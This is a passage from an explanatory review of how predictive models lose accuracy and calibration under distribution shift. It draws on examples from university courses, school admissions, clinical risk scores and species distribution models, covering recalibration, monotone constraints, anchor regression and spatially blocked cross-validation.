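One possible cause is a shift in everyone's scores. In a typical week, between a quarter and a half of the students at University A did the optional digital exercises, compared with no more than 10–18% at University B. If a model associates these exercises with low risk, it will overestimate the risk of most students at University B. For example, adding 2 to every student's log-odds raises a predicted risk of 27% to 73% but leaves the order of students, and so the AUC, unchanged. A simulation in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation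 at Matched Admissibility* (2026) shows the same pattern. As the researchers rescaled the inputs by increasing amounts, one model's AUC stayed at 0.843 while its probabilities became less accurate.

The researchers' choice of threshold may also have contributed. They picked the one that maximised sensitivity (the share of at-risk students flagged) plus specificity (the share of other students left unflagged) on the training examples. When a forest separates its training students almost perfectly, a wide range of thresholds works equally well on them. New students' scores are less extreme, and most may fall on one side of the chosen threshold.

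Schwerter and colleagues then reset the threshold to match the at-risk rate of the target course. This substantially improved the classifications but left the AUC unchanged, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Results at the other university still fell short of the in-sample scores. The researchers call this test an optimistic upper bound because the target course's at-risk rate is not known until after the exam.

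Resetting the threshold also means missing more at-risk students. In the example, flagging 14% of the target class means choosing 140 of the 256 students with low engagement. If the choice is random, about 46 of the 140 will be at risk. Accuracy rises from 64% to 81%, but the share of at-risk students the university finds falls from 90% to 33%. If it has enough tutors, the university may prefer the old threshold despite its false alarms.

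### Recalibrating the probabilities

Platt scaling corrects predicted probabilities by passing a model's score s through a logistic curve:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The analyst fits the curve's parameters, a and b, to students with known outcomes. As long as a is positive, the curve doesn't change how students rank by predicted risk. Schwerter and colleagues fitted the curve to the training course and applied it to the others. This brought predictions close to the observed rates between Logic-A and TCS-A, but the predicted risks in Logic-B remained too high for all three models. The curve's average prediction roughly matches the at-risk rate in the data it is fitted to. That rate was 56%, and the fit used no outcomes from Logic-B, where only 14% of students were at risk.

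Elastic net needed smaller corrections than the tree ensembles. Fitting the calibration curve to training predictions is especially risky for a forest. If the forest completely separates its training students by outcome, the best-fitting curve approaches a step function, and new students get probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Fitting the curve to held-out predictions can avoid this.

If only the at-risk rate has changed and the source probabilities are accurate, a simple formula corrects them. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use it for medical risk scores. With r for the at-risk rate,

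target odds = source odds × [r(target) / (1 − r(target))] ÷ [r(source) / (1 − r(source))]

When the rate falls from 56% to 14%, the multiplier is 0.128. For a student with low engagement, this lowers the source odds of 3.82 (a risk of 79%) to 0.49 (33%), as in the table. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the ratio of target to source rates can also be used to weight the training examples when retraining the model.

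The university still needs the target rate. It could use last year's exam results or estimate the rate from the share of students flagged:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.47 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.14, which is correct. But the sensitivity and false alarm rate must come from held-out students. If a forest had the same rates on new students but a sensitivity of 97% and a false alarm rate of 5% on its training examples, the training rates would give an estimate of 46% instead of 14%.

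Poorly calibrated probabilities also make other estimates of the target rate less reliable. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested an iterative method that estimates this rate from a model's probabilities on unlabelled cases. The method's estimates got worse as the researchers distorted the probabilities, but they stayed far closer to the true rate than estimates made without correction.

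Correcting for a change in outcome rates can also fail with tree ensembles. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), researchers removed many examples of the more common outcome before training random forests, then used a formula to undo the change in rates. The more features the forest considered at each split, the higher its estimated rate of the rarer outcome. Considering more features makes the trees more alike and their average prediction more extreme, and the formula does not correct for this.

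### School admissions after grades rose

In the German courses, nobody knows the true rule linking behaviour to exam results. But in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) studied New York City high schools, most of which publish their admission rules. A programme with 100 seats takes the best 100 applicants under its rule, so a student who would get in one year might miss out the next if the other applicants are stronger. This is concept shift because the same student can get a different outcome, even though the rule stays the same.

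The researchers used applications to 199 programmes, 107,128 from 2021 and 104,501 from 2022. They simulated admission decisions with the same rules in both years, so that only the applicants changed. They then trained a ridge logistic regression for each programme on 2021 data and tested it on pools with a growing share of 2022 applicants. They ranked applicants by predicted score and predicted admission for the highest-ranked until the seats were filled, rather than using a fixed threshold.

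Accuracy barely fell for programmes that rank all applicants in a single list, but it fell more for those with several lists, such as separate ones for students with low, medium and high grades. Dong and colleagues proved that no model with a fixed threshold can fully represent a rule with a limited number of seats, and that a model that ranks applicants by one score can represent only rules that amount to a single list. Accuracy fell even on the 2021 applicants in the mixed pools, because the newcomers changed who got in.

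Some programmes rank applicants by grade tier and break ties by lottery number. In 2022, grades changed so that more than half of the students were in the top tier. Logistic regression held up under this change when used with ranking, but did much worse with a fixed threshold. The researchers also replaced logistic regression with XGBoost, constrained so that, for instance, a better grade tier could never lower an applicant's score. The XGBoost models became brittle under the same change.

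Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to strict monotonicity. In logistic regression, increasing a feature with a positive weight always raises the score. XGBoost's constraint is weaker. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the prediction for a higher value must be at least as high as the prediction for a lower one, so two applicants with different lottery numbers can tie.

An example shows how ties can ruin the ranking. A programme fills 100 seats by tier and then by lottery number, with lower numbers first. In the first year, 60 applicants are in the top tier and 100 in the second, so all 60 get in, along with the 40 second-tier applicants with the lowest lottery numbers. The next year, all 160 applicants are in the top tier, so the lottery decides every place. Suppose that lottery numbers are spread evenly within each tier and the analyst breaks ties at random.

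| Model trained on the first year | Correct predictions in the second year |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, top 100 by score | 100% |
| Boosted trees with one split each, top 100 by score | 72% |
| Fully grown decision tree, top 100 by score | 53% |
| Fully grown decision tree, threshold of 50% | 62.5% |

The fully grown tree learns that everyone in the top tier gets in, so it gives all 160 applicants the same score. Logistic regression learns from the second tier that a lower lottery number helps, and because it has a single weight for the lottery number, it applies the same effect to the top tier. Boosted trees with one split each also apply the lottery's effect to both tiers, but they learn only one step, at the first year's cut-off. They therefore rank applicants with the best 40% of lottery numbers above the rest but cannot order the applicants within either group.

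### Whether monotone constraints would protect trees

A monotone constraint would not change any of the tree results in this table. In the first year, a better lottery number never hurts an applicant, so the trees already satisfy the constraint. The constraint prevents reversals but allows ties, which are the problem here. According to XGBoost's documentation, the constraint can leave some training methods with no permissible split and make trees unnecessarily shallow. Shallower trees could create more ties.

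Logistic regression succeeds partly because it is strictly monotonic, but also because it adds the effects of grade tier and lottery number separately, so it applies what it learned in one tier to the other. This additive structure matches the admission rule. The researchers had also tailored the features to each programme's rule, adding interactions where necessary, which gave the linear models an unusually good description of the process.

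A linear component, like the lasso in Zhang and colleagues' hybrid, can give trees the same protection. If an analyst boosts monotone trees on the errors of a logistic regression and adds the two scores, the total rises strictly wherever the linear part does. In the example, the trees would add the same amount for tied applicants, and the linear part would order them correctly.

Monotonicity constraints are still useful because they prevent a model from predicting, in any population, that a better grade lowers the chance of admission. A flexible model can learn this error from a few noisy cases, and the error may matter more when such cases become common. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, two monotone models had no monotonicity violations at any of 15 levels of covariate shift, while two unconstrained neural networks had more than 50,000 each,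 mostly on inputs far from the training data.

Protecting a model with monotonicity constraints may reduce its accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared boosted trees with and without these constraints on five credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The constraints consistently had a modest effect on how well the models ranked borrowers, and LightGBM did very slightly better with them on one dataset. The loss in performance depended mainly on whether the constraints matched the true relationships in the data.

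The published rules of the New York programmes fix the direction of each effect, but no such rules exist for learning traces. An analyst might reasonably constrain a model so that submitting more exercises never raises a student's predicted risk. At University B, however, students who already had enough points for the exam could stop submitting, so a late fall in submissions may be a poor indicator of their risk. Even with the constraint, the model could still overestimate the risk of students who had met the requirement.

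## Clinical risk models tested at other hospitals

A hospital that adopts a risk model built elsewhere faces much the same problem as a university that reuses a model from another course. Medical researchers check for it with external validation, testing the finished model on patients from another hospital or a later period. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so it measures source accuracy.

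*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children with abdominal pain. A language model extracts features such as temperature, blood counts and ultrasound findings from a clinical note, and a conventional classifier predicts the diagnosis. To choose the classifier, the researchers trained five models on the records of 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on other Regensburg patients and on 301 children at a hospital in Düsseldorf.

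The table gives the results as percentages. Specificity here is the share of children without appendicitis whom the model cleared. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that gives every child the same diagnosis scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, Regensburg | Accuracy, Düsseldorf | Specificity, Regensburg | Specificity, Düsseldorf | Balanced accuracy, Regensburg | Balanced accuracy, Düsseldorf |
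|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 46.5 | 90.7 | 69.1 |
| Random forest | 89.0 | 76.7 | 93.9 | 42.3 | 88.1 | 64.8 |
| Decision tree | 87.0 | 73.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 87.5 | 64.8 |
| LightGBM | 81.5 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 83.8 | 66.5 |
| Logistic regression | 78.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 |

XGBoost was the most accurate model at both hospitals. Logistic regression lost the least accuracy, 0.4 points, but was the least accurate model at Regensburg. The random forest and the single decision tree were more accurate than logistic regression at Regensburg and less accurate at Düsseldorf. These rank reversals do not involve the best source model. The largest-gap claim also fails, since the decision tree lost 13.2 points and XGBoost lost 8.4.

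Some of the margins are tiny. At Düsseldorf, logistic regression diagnosed 235 children correctly and the random forest 231. At Regensburg, XGBoost got one more child right than the random forest. (The Regensburg counts add up to 200 children, two fewer than the stated test set of 202.)

### Why the accuracy of logistic regression barely changed

Appendicitis was much more common in the Düsseldorf data, where 230 of the 301 children had it (76.4%), compared with 85 of 200 (42.5%) at Regensburg. Accuracy depends on this rate:

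accuracy = appendicitis rate × sensitivity + (1 − appendicitis rate) × specificity

At Düsseldorf, the sensitivity of logistic regression rose from 87.1% to 93.9%, but its specificity fell from 72.2% to 26.8%. It wrongly flagged 52 of the 71 children who did not have appendicitis. This hardly affected its accuracy because most of the children there had appendicitis. A rule that diagnosed appendicitis in every child would have been 76.4% accurate, only 1.7 points below logistic regression.

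If logistic regression had kept its Regensburg sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy at Düsseldorf would have risen to 83.5%. The change in the appendicitis rate therefore hid a loss of about 5.5 points. By the same calculation, the random forest lost 8.3 points and XGBoost lost 13.9.

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the appendicitis rate. On this measure, logistic regression lost 19.3 points, more than LightGBM's 17.3, and came last at both hospitals. It was 4.5 points behind the random forest at Düsseldorf, so the reversal between them disappears. A doctor's choice of model should depend on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Logistic regression missed 14 cases of appendicitis at Düsseldorf and the random forest missed 29, but logistic regression did so by flagging 268 of the 301 children.

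A badly placed threshold, as in the German university courses, accounts for only part of the loss. The AUC of the complete system, with XGBoost as its classifier, fell from 0.982 to 0.804. If the scores of sick and healthy children follow normal distributions with equal spread, these AUCs correspond to balanced accuracies of about 93% and 73% at the best possible threshold. (The system's published counts at Düsseldorf match LightGBM's exactly, so the second AUC may belong to either boosted model.)

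The Düsseldorf children do not seem to have been harder to diagnose. Bateni and Abdolali gave written versions of the records to general-purpose language models that they had not trained on either hospital's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 75.5% at Regensburg, about 15 points below XGBoost, and 76.0% at Düsseldorf, about 7 points above it. This suggests that the classifiers had learned patterns peculiar to Regensburg. The evidence is tentative, because GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy at Regensburg fell to 64% when the researchers swapped the two halves of each note.

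The length of the child's hospital stay, one of the system's features, may be unstable because it depends on a hospital's discharge policy as well as on the diagnosis. Doctors do not know it when a child arrives. The two hospitals also selected patients differently. For example, the Düsseldorf data exclude children with chronic intestinal disease and those already taking antibiotics.

### Reviews of machine learning and logistic regression

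The appendicitis study is one small comparison among hundreds. For *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) searched the medical literature from January 2016 to August 2017 and found 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data. They counted ridge, lasso and elastic net as logistic regression. The machine learning models were mainly single trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

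Christodoulou and colleagues measured differences in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because AUC cannot exceed 1. They rated 145 of the 282 comparisons as having a low risk of bias. In these, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, this interval would correspond to an AUC between about 0.71 and 0.78 for machine learning. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, logit(AUC) was on average 0.34 higher for machine learning, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 against 0.75.

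The most common problem was validation, which was unclear or potentially biased for at least one model in 48 of the 71 studies. Some researchers had tuned settings or selected features on all the data, including the test cases, which tends to inflate the measured performance of a flexible model more than that of a simple one.

These results are almost entirely about source accuracy. Only seven of the studies used any external validation, mostly by training on earlier patients and testing on later ones. The review therefore gives little evidence that logistic regression transfers better. It does weaken one premise of the reversal claim, that tree ensembles are more accurate than logistic regression at the hospital where they were trained. The studies also predate much of the clinical use of gradient boosting, and their most common alternative to regression was single trees, which did worse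 than the other machine learning methods.

Later reviews of particular conditions have not settled whether machine learning outperforms logistic regression. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) pooled six studies and found an average AUC of 0.70 for machine learning and 0.62 for logistic regression, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026), internally validated machine learning models had an average AUC of 0.75, and the others, mostly logistic regressions, averaged 0.76.

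*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) is more relevant here because it compares externally validated models. These predict whether the join a surgeon makes after removing a stomach cancer will leak. Two machine learning models averaged 0.846 and four regression models averaged 0.775 (p = 0.094). This difference is in the opposite direction to the reversal claim, but six models are very few. The models were also tested on different patients, so one group could average higher because its patients were easier to classify.

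The results may be close because routine clinical records contain limited information about the outcome. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 clinical prediction tasks and found that changing the kind of model brought diminishing gains when the variables stayed the same, while adding new measurements could bring larger gains. The paper also estimated the highest balanced accuracy any model could reach on three large datasets. For hospital readmission among patients with diabetes, the estimate was 62.25%, and the best model reached 62.23%.

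That near-perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers derived the ceiling from a model's own predicted probabilities. Any well-calibrated model will come close to a ceiling calculated this way, even if a better model exists. The researchers recognise that an underfitted model gives too low an estimate and treat the readmission figure as a lower bound. A ceiling for one population also does not determine how much accuracy a model keeps in another.

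### A gastric cancer score at three other hospitals

Logistic regression performed best outside the training hospital in a study of 738 patients with gastric cancer. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, predicted how well tumours would respond to immunochemotherapy given before surgery. They trained ten kinds of model on 335 patients from one hospital, then tested them on 114 later patients there and 289 patients from three other hospitals. Ridge logistic regression had an AUC of 0.816 on the later patients and 0.830 at the other hospitals, where no tree ensemble exceeded 0.81.

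The researchers say that the tree ensembles overfitted, citing AUCs as high as 0.99 on the training patients. As in the German courses, these training scores do not measure the shift gap.

The conditions also suited a linear model. Before training, the researchers had chosen five blood markers, and each differed in the same direction between responders and other patients in all three groups. The response rate was also nearly constant, at 41% to 42%. The researchers then chose logistic regression partly because of its external AUC, which was about 0.02 higher than that of the best tree ensemble. Using the external AUC to choose the model makes that score slightly optimistic.

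### Anchor regression and anchor boosting

An analyst with training data from several hospitals can use the differences among the hospitals to make a model less dependent on local practice. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure, acute kidney injury, and blood levels of lactate and of creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

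Anchor regression is a linear regression with an extra penalty on each database's average error. It minimises the sum, over all training databases, of

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²

where n is the number of observations in the database. Positive and negative errors cancel in the average, so it is large only if the model predicts consistently too high or too low there. With γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the model away from features whose use leads to different average errors in different places.

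To see the penalty's benefits and drawbacks, suppose the outcome equals the severity of a patient's illness, which has mean 0 and variance 1 at every hospital. The model's only input is the dose of a drug, which equals severity plus h, the hospital's prescribing habit. h is −1 at one training hospital and 1 at the other. If the model predicts b times the dose, the average loss per patient is (1 − b)² + γb², which is smallest when b = 1 / (1 + γ).

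| γ | Weight b | Squared error at the training hospitals | Squared error at a new hospital with h = 0 | Squared error at a new hospital with h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The penalty raises the error at the training hospitals and at a new hospital with average habits, but greatly reduces it at a new hospital with extreme habits. The best γ for a new hospital is h², which the analyst cannot determine from the training data.

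Londschien and colleagues also created anchor boosting, which applies the penalty to boosted trees. It fits each new tree to each case's remaining error plus γ − 1 times the average error in that case's database. Anchor regression has a theoretical guarantee for shifts that are like those among the training databases but larger, and this guarantee does not extend to the trees. The researchers rely partly on the trees' constant predictions outside the training range.

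The researchers tested models on each of six core databases after training them on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing, because these differed most from the rest. One came from a Chinese children's hospital, one from Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one from Chicago hospitals with sparser records.

Anchor boosting predicted creatinine 24 hours ahead with about 1% less squared error than ordinary boosting on four databases, and about 3% less on the children's hospital. Anchor regression cut the linear model's error by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. These are the gains at a well-chosen γ. When the researchers chose γ by leaving out one core database at a time, they typically got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three most unusual databases.

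To judge whether such percentages matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. For several databases, the penalty roughly doubled that number. The penalty helped both tree and linear models, so both are sensitive to local practice. The experiments don't show which kind transfers better, because they test only what the penalty adds to each.

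For the linear models, raising the elastic net penalty tenfold lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten, which suggests that shrinking the weights had already provided some of the effect of a larger γ. The researchers saw no such clear trade-off when they varied the number and depth of the boosted trees.

### Calibration as patients change over the years

A model's predicted risks can also drift from the true rates over time, even at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied this at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained seven models on admissions from 2003 to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

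According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), the AUCs of the seven models stayed at roughly 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. An average prediction that stayed at 7.7% would have been 24% too high by the end. All seven models overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

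Davis and colleagues linked the general rise in overprediction to the falling injury rate, and they linked the differences between models to changes in how the features related to the outcome. The flexible models therefore performed better under concept shift here, the opposite of the result for New York school admissions.

The type of penalty used in a regression may matter as much as the type of model. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. The performance of ridge logistic regression drifted about as little as that of the random forest, and both were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients than other regressions were.

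Other studies favour logistic regression. Researchers often measure calibration with the calibration slope, which is the value of a in the Platt scaling formula when s is the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression had slopes of about 1 in later periods, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for boosted trees and random forests.

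The same review wrongly attributes a random forest's calibration slope of 1.412 to overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme and pushes the slope below 1. The figure comes from *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, a study that distinguished type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults. The forest's predictions in that study were not extreme enough, which can result from averaging many trees. Gradient boosting had a slope of 0.979, closer to 1 than logistic regression's 0.903.

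Forests can also err badly in the other direction. The forest in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026), a study of thyroid cancer, kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 in external validation, but its calibration slope was 0.304. With that slope and no other correction, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to a true risk of about 71%. It predicted about 1.6 times as many cases as occurred.

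EuroSCORE, a long-established score that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, also became less well calibrated over time. In British and Irish data on 317,292 operations from 2001 to 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were probably operating on patients with more risk factors (covariate shift), which raised the predictions, while surgery itself became safer (concept shift).

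Changes in record-keeping can do similar damage. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them. Calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in the available features than with changes in the patients.

### Sample size, training hospitals and model family

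Models compared in the same study are usually trained on the same patients from the same hospitals. Sample size and the number of hospitals therefore cannot by themselves explain why one model beats another within a study, but they can help explain why the best model differs between studies.

Sample size probably matters, because a flexible model needs more examples to separate real patterns from chance. The results roughly fit this explanation: logistic regression transferred best after training on 335 patients with gastric cancer, and the random forest held its calibration better after training on a year of admissions from a national hospital system. However, XGBoost stayed ahead at Düsseldorf after training on only 580 children. None of these studies varied sample size while holding hospitals and features fixed, so the explanation is plausible but untested by them.

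The number of training hospitals is a less well-supported explanation. In the intensive-care study, data from other databases were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of the six core databases. For predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients, although the models for that hospital had one more training database. Similarity between the training and target patients mattered far more than one extra source. Londschien and colleagues did not compare training on one database with training on several, which would test the explanation directly.

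Model family alone poorly explains how much accuracy a model loses at another hospital. XGBoost and LightGBM are both boosted trees, and Bateni and Abdolali trained them on the same children. But their accuracies differed by 8 points at Regensburg, and one lost 8.4 points at Düsseldorf while the other lost 0.8. The gap between their losses was larger than the gap between LightGBM's and logistic regression's. Among the kidney-injury and mortality models, ridge regression also behaved more like a forest than like the other regressions in one task.

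Differences between the hospitals are a better explanation for most of the loss. At Düsseldorf, all five models lost 17 to 24 points of balanced accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by about 9 points.

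## Species distribution models moved to new regions

Ecologists often survey a species in one region and need predictions for another. A species distribution model uses features such as temperature, rainfall and land cover to estimate the probability that a species occurs at a site. Most methods train on sites where surveyors found the species and sites where they did not, though some need only the sites where they found it.

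Ecologists move species distribution models to new places and times to plan protected areas, forecast the effects of a warmer climate and find where invasive species could settle (Yates, Bouchet and colleagues, 2018, *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models*). Five years before anyone found the zebra mussel in the Great Lakes region, transferred models predicted that it would establish itself there. Nobody acted on the prediction, and mitigation has cost $20–100 million a year.

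### Ten techniques in Finland

Heikkinen, Marmion and Luoto (2012), in *Does the Interpolation Accuracy of Species Distribution Models Come at the Expense of Transferability?*, tested ten techniques on national records of birds, butterflies and plants in Finland. They compared how well each technique filled gaps within a sampled area and how well it predicted new areas.

Their regression methods were generalised linear models (GLMs, usually logistic regressions for presence and absence data), generalised additive models (GAMs, which add up one smooth curve per feature) and MARS, which joins straight-line segments. Their machine learning methods were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks, Maxent (a regularised model fitted to presence records) and GARP, which evolves a set of rules. The other two of the ten methods were a single classification tree and mixture discriminant analysis.

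Every technique was less accurate in new areas. GLMs, GAMs, Maxent, boosted trees and neural networks transferred well overall, while random forests, GARP and MARS lost much more accuracy. Random forests tend to be the most accurate method within a study area, but their AUC transferred second worst. This nearly fits the claim that the method most accurate on the training distribution loses the most accuracy under shift.

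Simplicity explains only part of the pattern. Boosted trees are also tree ensembles, yet they, Maxent and GAMs were the only three techniques that were accurate in the sampled area and also transferred well. MARS, a regression method, transferred poorly. Heikkinen and colleagues concluded that there was "no simple answer" to the question in their title. The species mattered too, since plant models transferred less well than bird or butterfly models.

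### A full reversal for trout

Wenger and Olden (2012), in *Assessing transferability of ecological models*, found a much clearer reversal. They modelled where brook trout and brown trout live in the western United States, using random forests, neural networks and generalised linear mixed models, which are regressions with extra terms for groups of related observations. According to Methods Blog's *Why Simpler Models are Better* (2012), random forests performed best on randomly held-out sites, followed by neural networks and then the mixed models. When the researchers held out whole geographic bands instead, the mixed models performed best.

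Wenger and Olden add that the machine learning methods transferred poorly "unless complexity is constrained", so their result does not show that every random forest transfers poorly. In a 2013 conference talk, *Simpler Species Distribution Models Yield Better Predictions*, they reported that the simplest of five brook trout models transferred best, although it performed worst on the data used to fit it. The second result is a training score, so it does not measure source accuracy.

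The fitted curves for air temperature also differed, with a jagged curve from the random forest and a smooth hump from the mixed model. Methods Blog treated the jagged curve as a sign of overfitting, but a reader objected that both curves could be wrong. The mixed models used straight lines and quadratic curves, and a quadratic with a peak has to fall on both sides of it, whether or not the data show a decline there. The blogger agreed that quadratics are often too stiff. The mixed models may have transferred well partly because a hump is a good guess about how fish respond to temperature.

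### Why neighbouring sites flatter flexible models

Nearby sites tend to resemble one another, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) explains that a random split puts neighbouring sites in both the training and test sets, which inflates the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a region has 100 valleys with ten survey sites each. A climate map assigns one temperature to all ten sites in a valley, and a different temperature to each valley. Trout live in 80% of the cold valleys and 20% of the warm ones, and they occupy all ten sites in any valley where they live. The exceptions are accidents of history, such as a waterfall that kept trout out of a cold valley.

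| Model | Accuracy, random 30% of sites held out | Accuracy, whole valleys held out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on temperature | 80% | 80% |
| Fully grown decision tree | 100% | 68% |

Logistic regression predicts trout in cold valleys and none in warm ones, so it is right 80% of the time under either split. The fully grown tree uses temperature to identify each valley and predicts the outcome recorded there in the training data. Under a random split, the training set almost certainly contains sites from every valley, so the tree gets every test site right.

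For a new valley, the tree predicts the outcome of the valley with the closest temperature. The prediction is correct if both valleys follow the general pattern (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are exceptions (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so the expected accuracy is 68%.

A random forest would do no better here. It resamples sites instead of valleys, so nearly every tree trains on every valley and makes the same predictions. Scoring each site only with trees that did not train on it would also give about 100%, because those trees trained on its neighbours. But a tree limited to one split would score 80% whether the test held out random sites or whole valleys. An analyst choosing the tree's size would therefore pick the fully grown tree if they held out random sites and the small one if they held out valleys.

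This example has no distribution shift, because the new valleys come from the same population as the old ones. The tree appears to lose 32 points because its source score overstates its accuracy in new valleys. However, 100% is the right estimate if the analyst only wants to fill in unsurveyed sites within the same valleys. Some of the random forest's drop in the trout study may also come from an inflated starting score, in addition to any real difference between the bands.

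Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, used 100 simulated landscapes to test how well cross-validation estimates a random forest's error on new landscapes. They measured the true error by training on one landscape and predicting the other 99. Random splits underestimated this error, while holding out blocks of land gave much closer estimates.

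Random splits can favour complex regressions too. Roberts and colleagues simulated the body masses of 50 species, with close relatives resembling each other as neighbouring sites do, and chose among eight regressions of increasing complexity. Methods that ignored the relationships between species, including random cross-validation, picked the correct regression in only 12–18% of simulations and more often chose one that was too complex. Holding out groups of related species worked much better.

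### Holding out whole regions

Spatially blocked cross-validation splits the data into groups, each of which is a block of the map. When the groups are hospitals, courses or other populations, machine learning researchers often call the same method leave-one-domain-out validation. Roberts and colleagues used grouped cross-validation to test a model of habitat choice on the movements of 43 elk in Canada. The model seemed outstanding when the test set contained random locations from every elk, but its performance was lower on average and varied much more when they held out whole animals.

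If the blocks are too small, test sites near a boundary still have close neighbours in the training set. In the simulated landscapes, the model's errors were correlated over about ten grid cells, and blocks had to be substantially wider than that to give a good estimate. But a very large block may contain all the sites with a particular climate, such as the only mountains on the map. When that block is held out, the model has to extrapolate, and the score understates how accurately it would fill gaps between surveyed sites.

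Blocked validation can also be too optimistic, because the target region may differ from the training regions more than they differ from one another, as happened with the three most unusual databases in the intensive-care study.

Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, trained Maxent on records of three invasive plants from various combinations of continents and made 56 predictions for continents outside the training data. Every model scored well in random cross-validation, but the results on the new continents varied widely. This supports the claim about poor prediction, although Matsui compared models built with one technique on different data, not different techniques.

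Matsui compared the same model's AUC on pairs of new continents and found that the AUC on one did not reliably predict the AUC on the other. The AUC depends partly on the area chosen for the test. Adding a large desert where the plant cannot grow raises the AUC, because the model easily ranks those sites last.

### Western trees in opposite quarters

In *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, Charney and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on 108 tree species in the western United States. For each species, they divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of the plots where it grew. They trained models on one quarter and tested them on the opposite one, for instance training on the northeast and testing on the southwest. The features were 19 measures of temperature and rainfall. The table shows how often each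 of the 11 algorithms did better than chance.

| Algorithm | Share of transfers with AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| GLM | 79% |
| Single classification tree | 72% |
| Boosted trees | 71% |
| GAM | 69% |
| Flexible discriminant analysis | 69% |
| Ensemble of the other algorithms | 69% |
| Maxent | 68% |
| Random forest | 65% |
| Neural network | 64% |
| MARS | 59% |
| Range envelope | 46% |

GLMs beat chance most often and, along with Maxent and GAMs, had the highest average AUC in the new quarter. The random forest ranked much better within its training quarter than outside it. Like the trout study, these results favor simple models, but the evidence is weaker. GLMs did worse when Charney and colleagues removed strongly correlated climate variables. In a separate analysis that accounted for geographic distance, the algorithms did not differ significantly in AUC. The researchers also used default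 settings throughout, so a better-tuned forest might have ranked differently.

The range envelope, arguably the simplest algorithm, came last. It marks a site as suitable only if each climate variable falls within the range recorded where the species grows. In an unfamiliar climate it can rule out every site, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. That does not qualify as better than chance in the table, so the algorithm's score may look worse than it is.

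An AUC below 0.5 means a model tends to rank occupied sites below empty ones. This can happen even if the species responds to climate in the same way everywhere. Charney and colleagues suggest that their quarters often contained only part of the range of climates a species can live in.

Suppose a tree species grows best at 10 degrees, and its log-odds of occurring at a site are

2 − 0.06 × (temperature − 10)²

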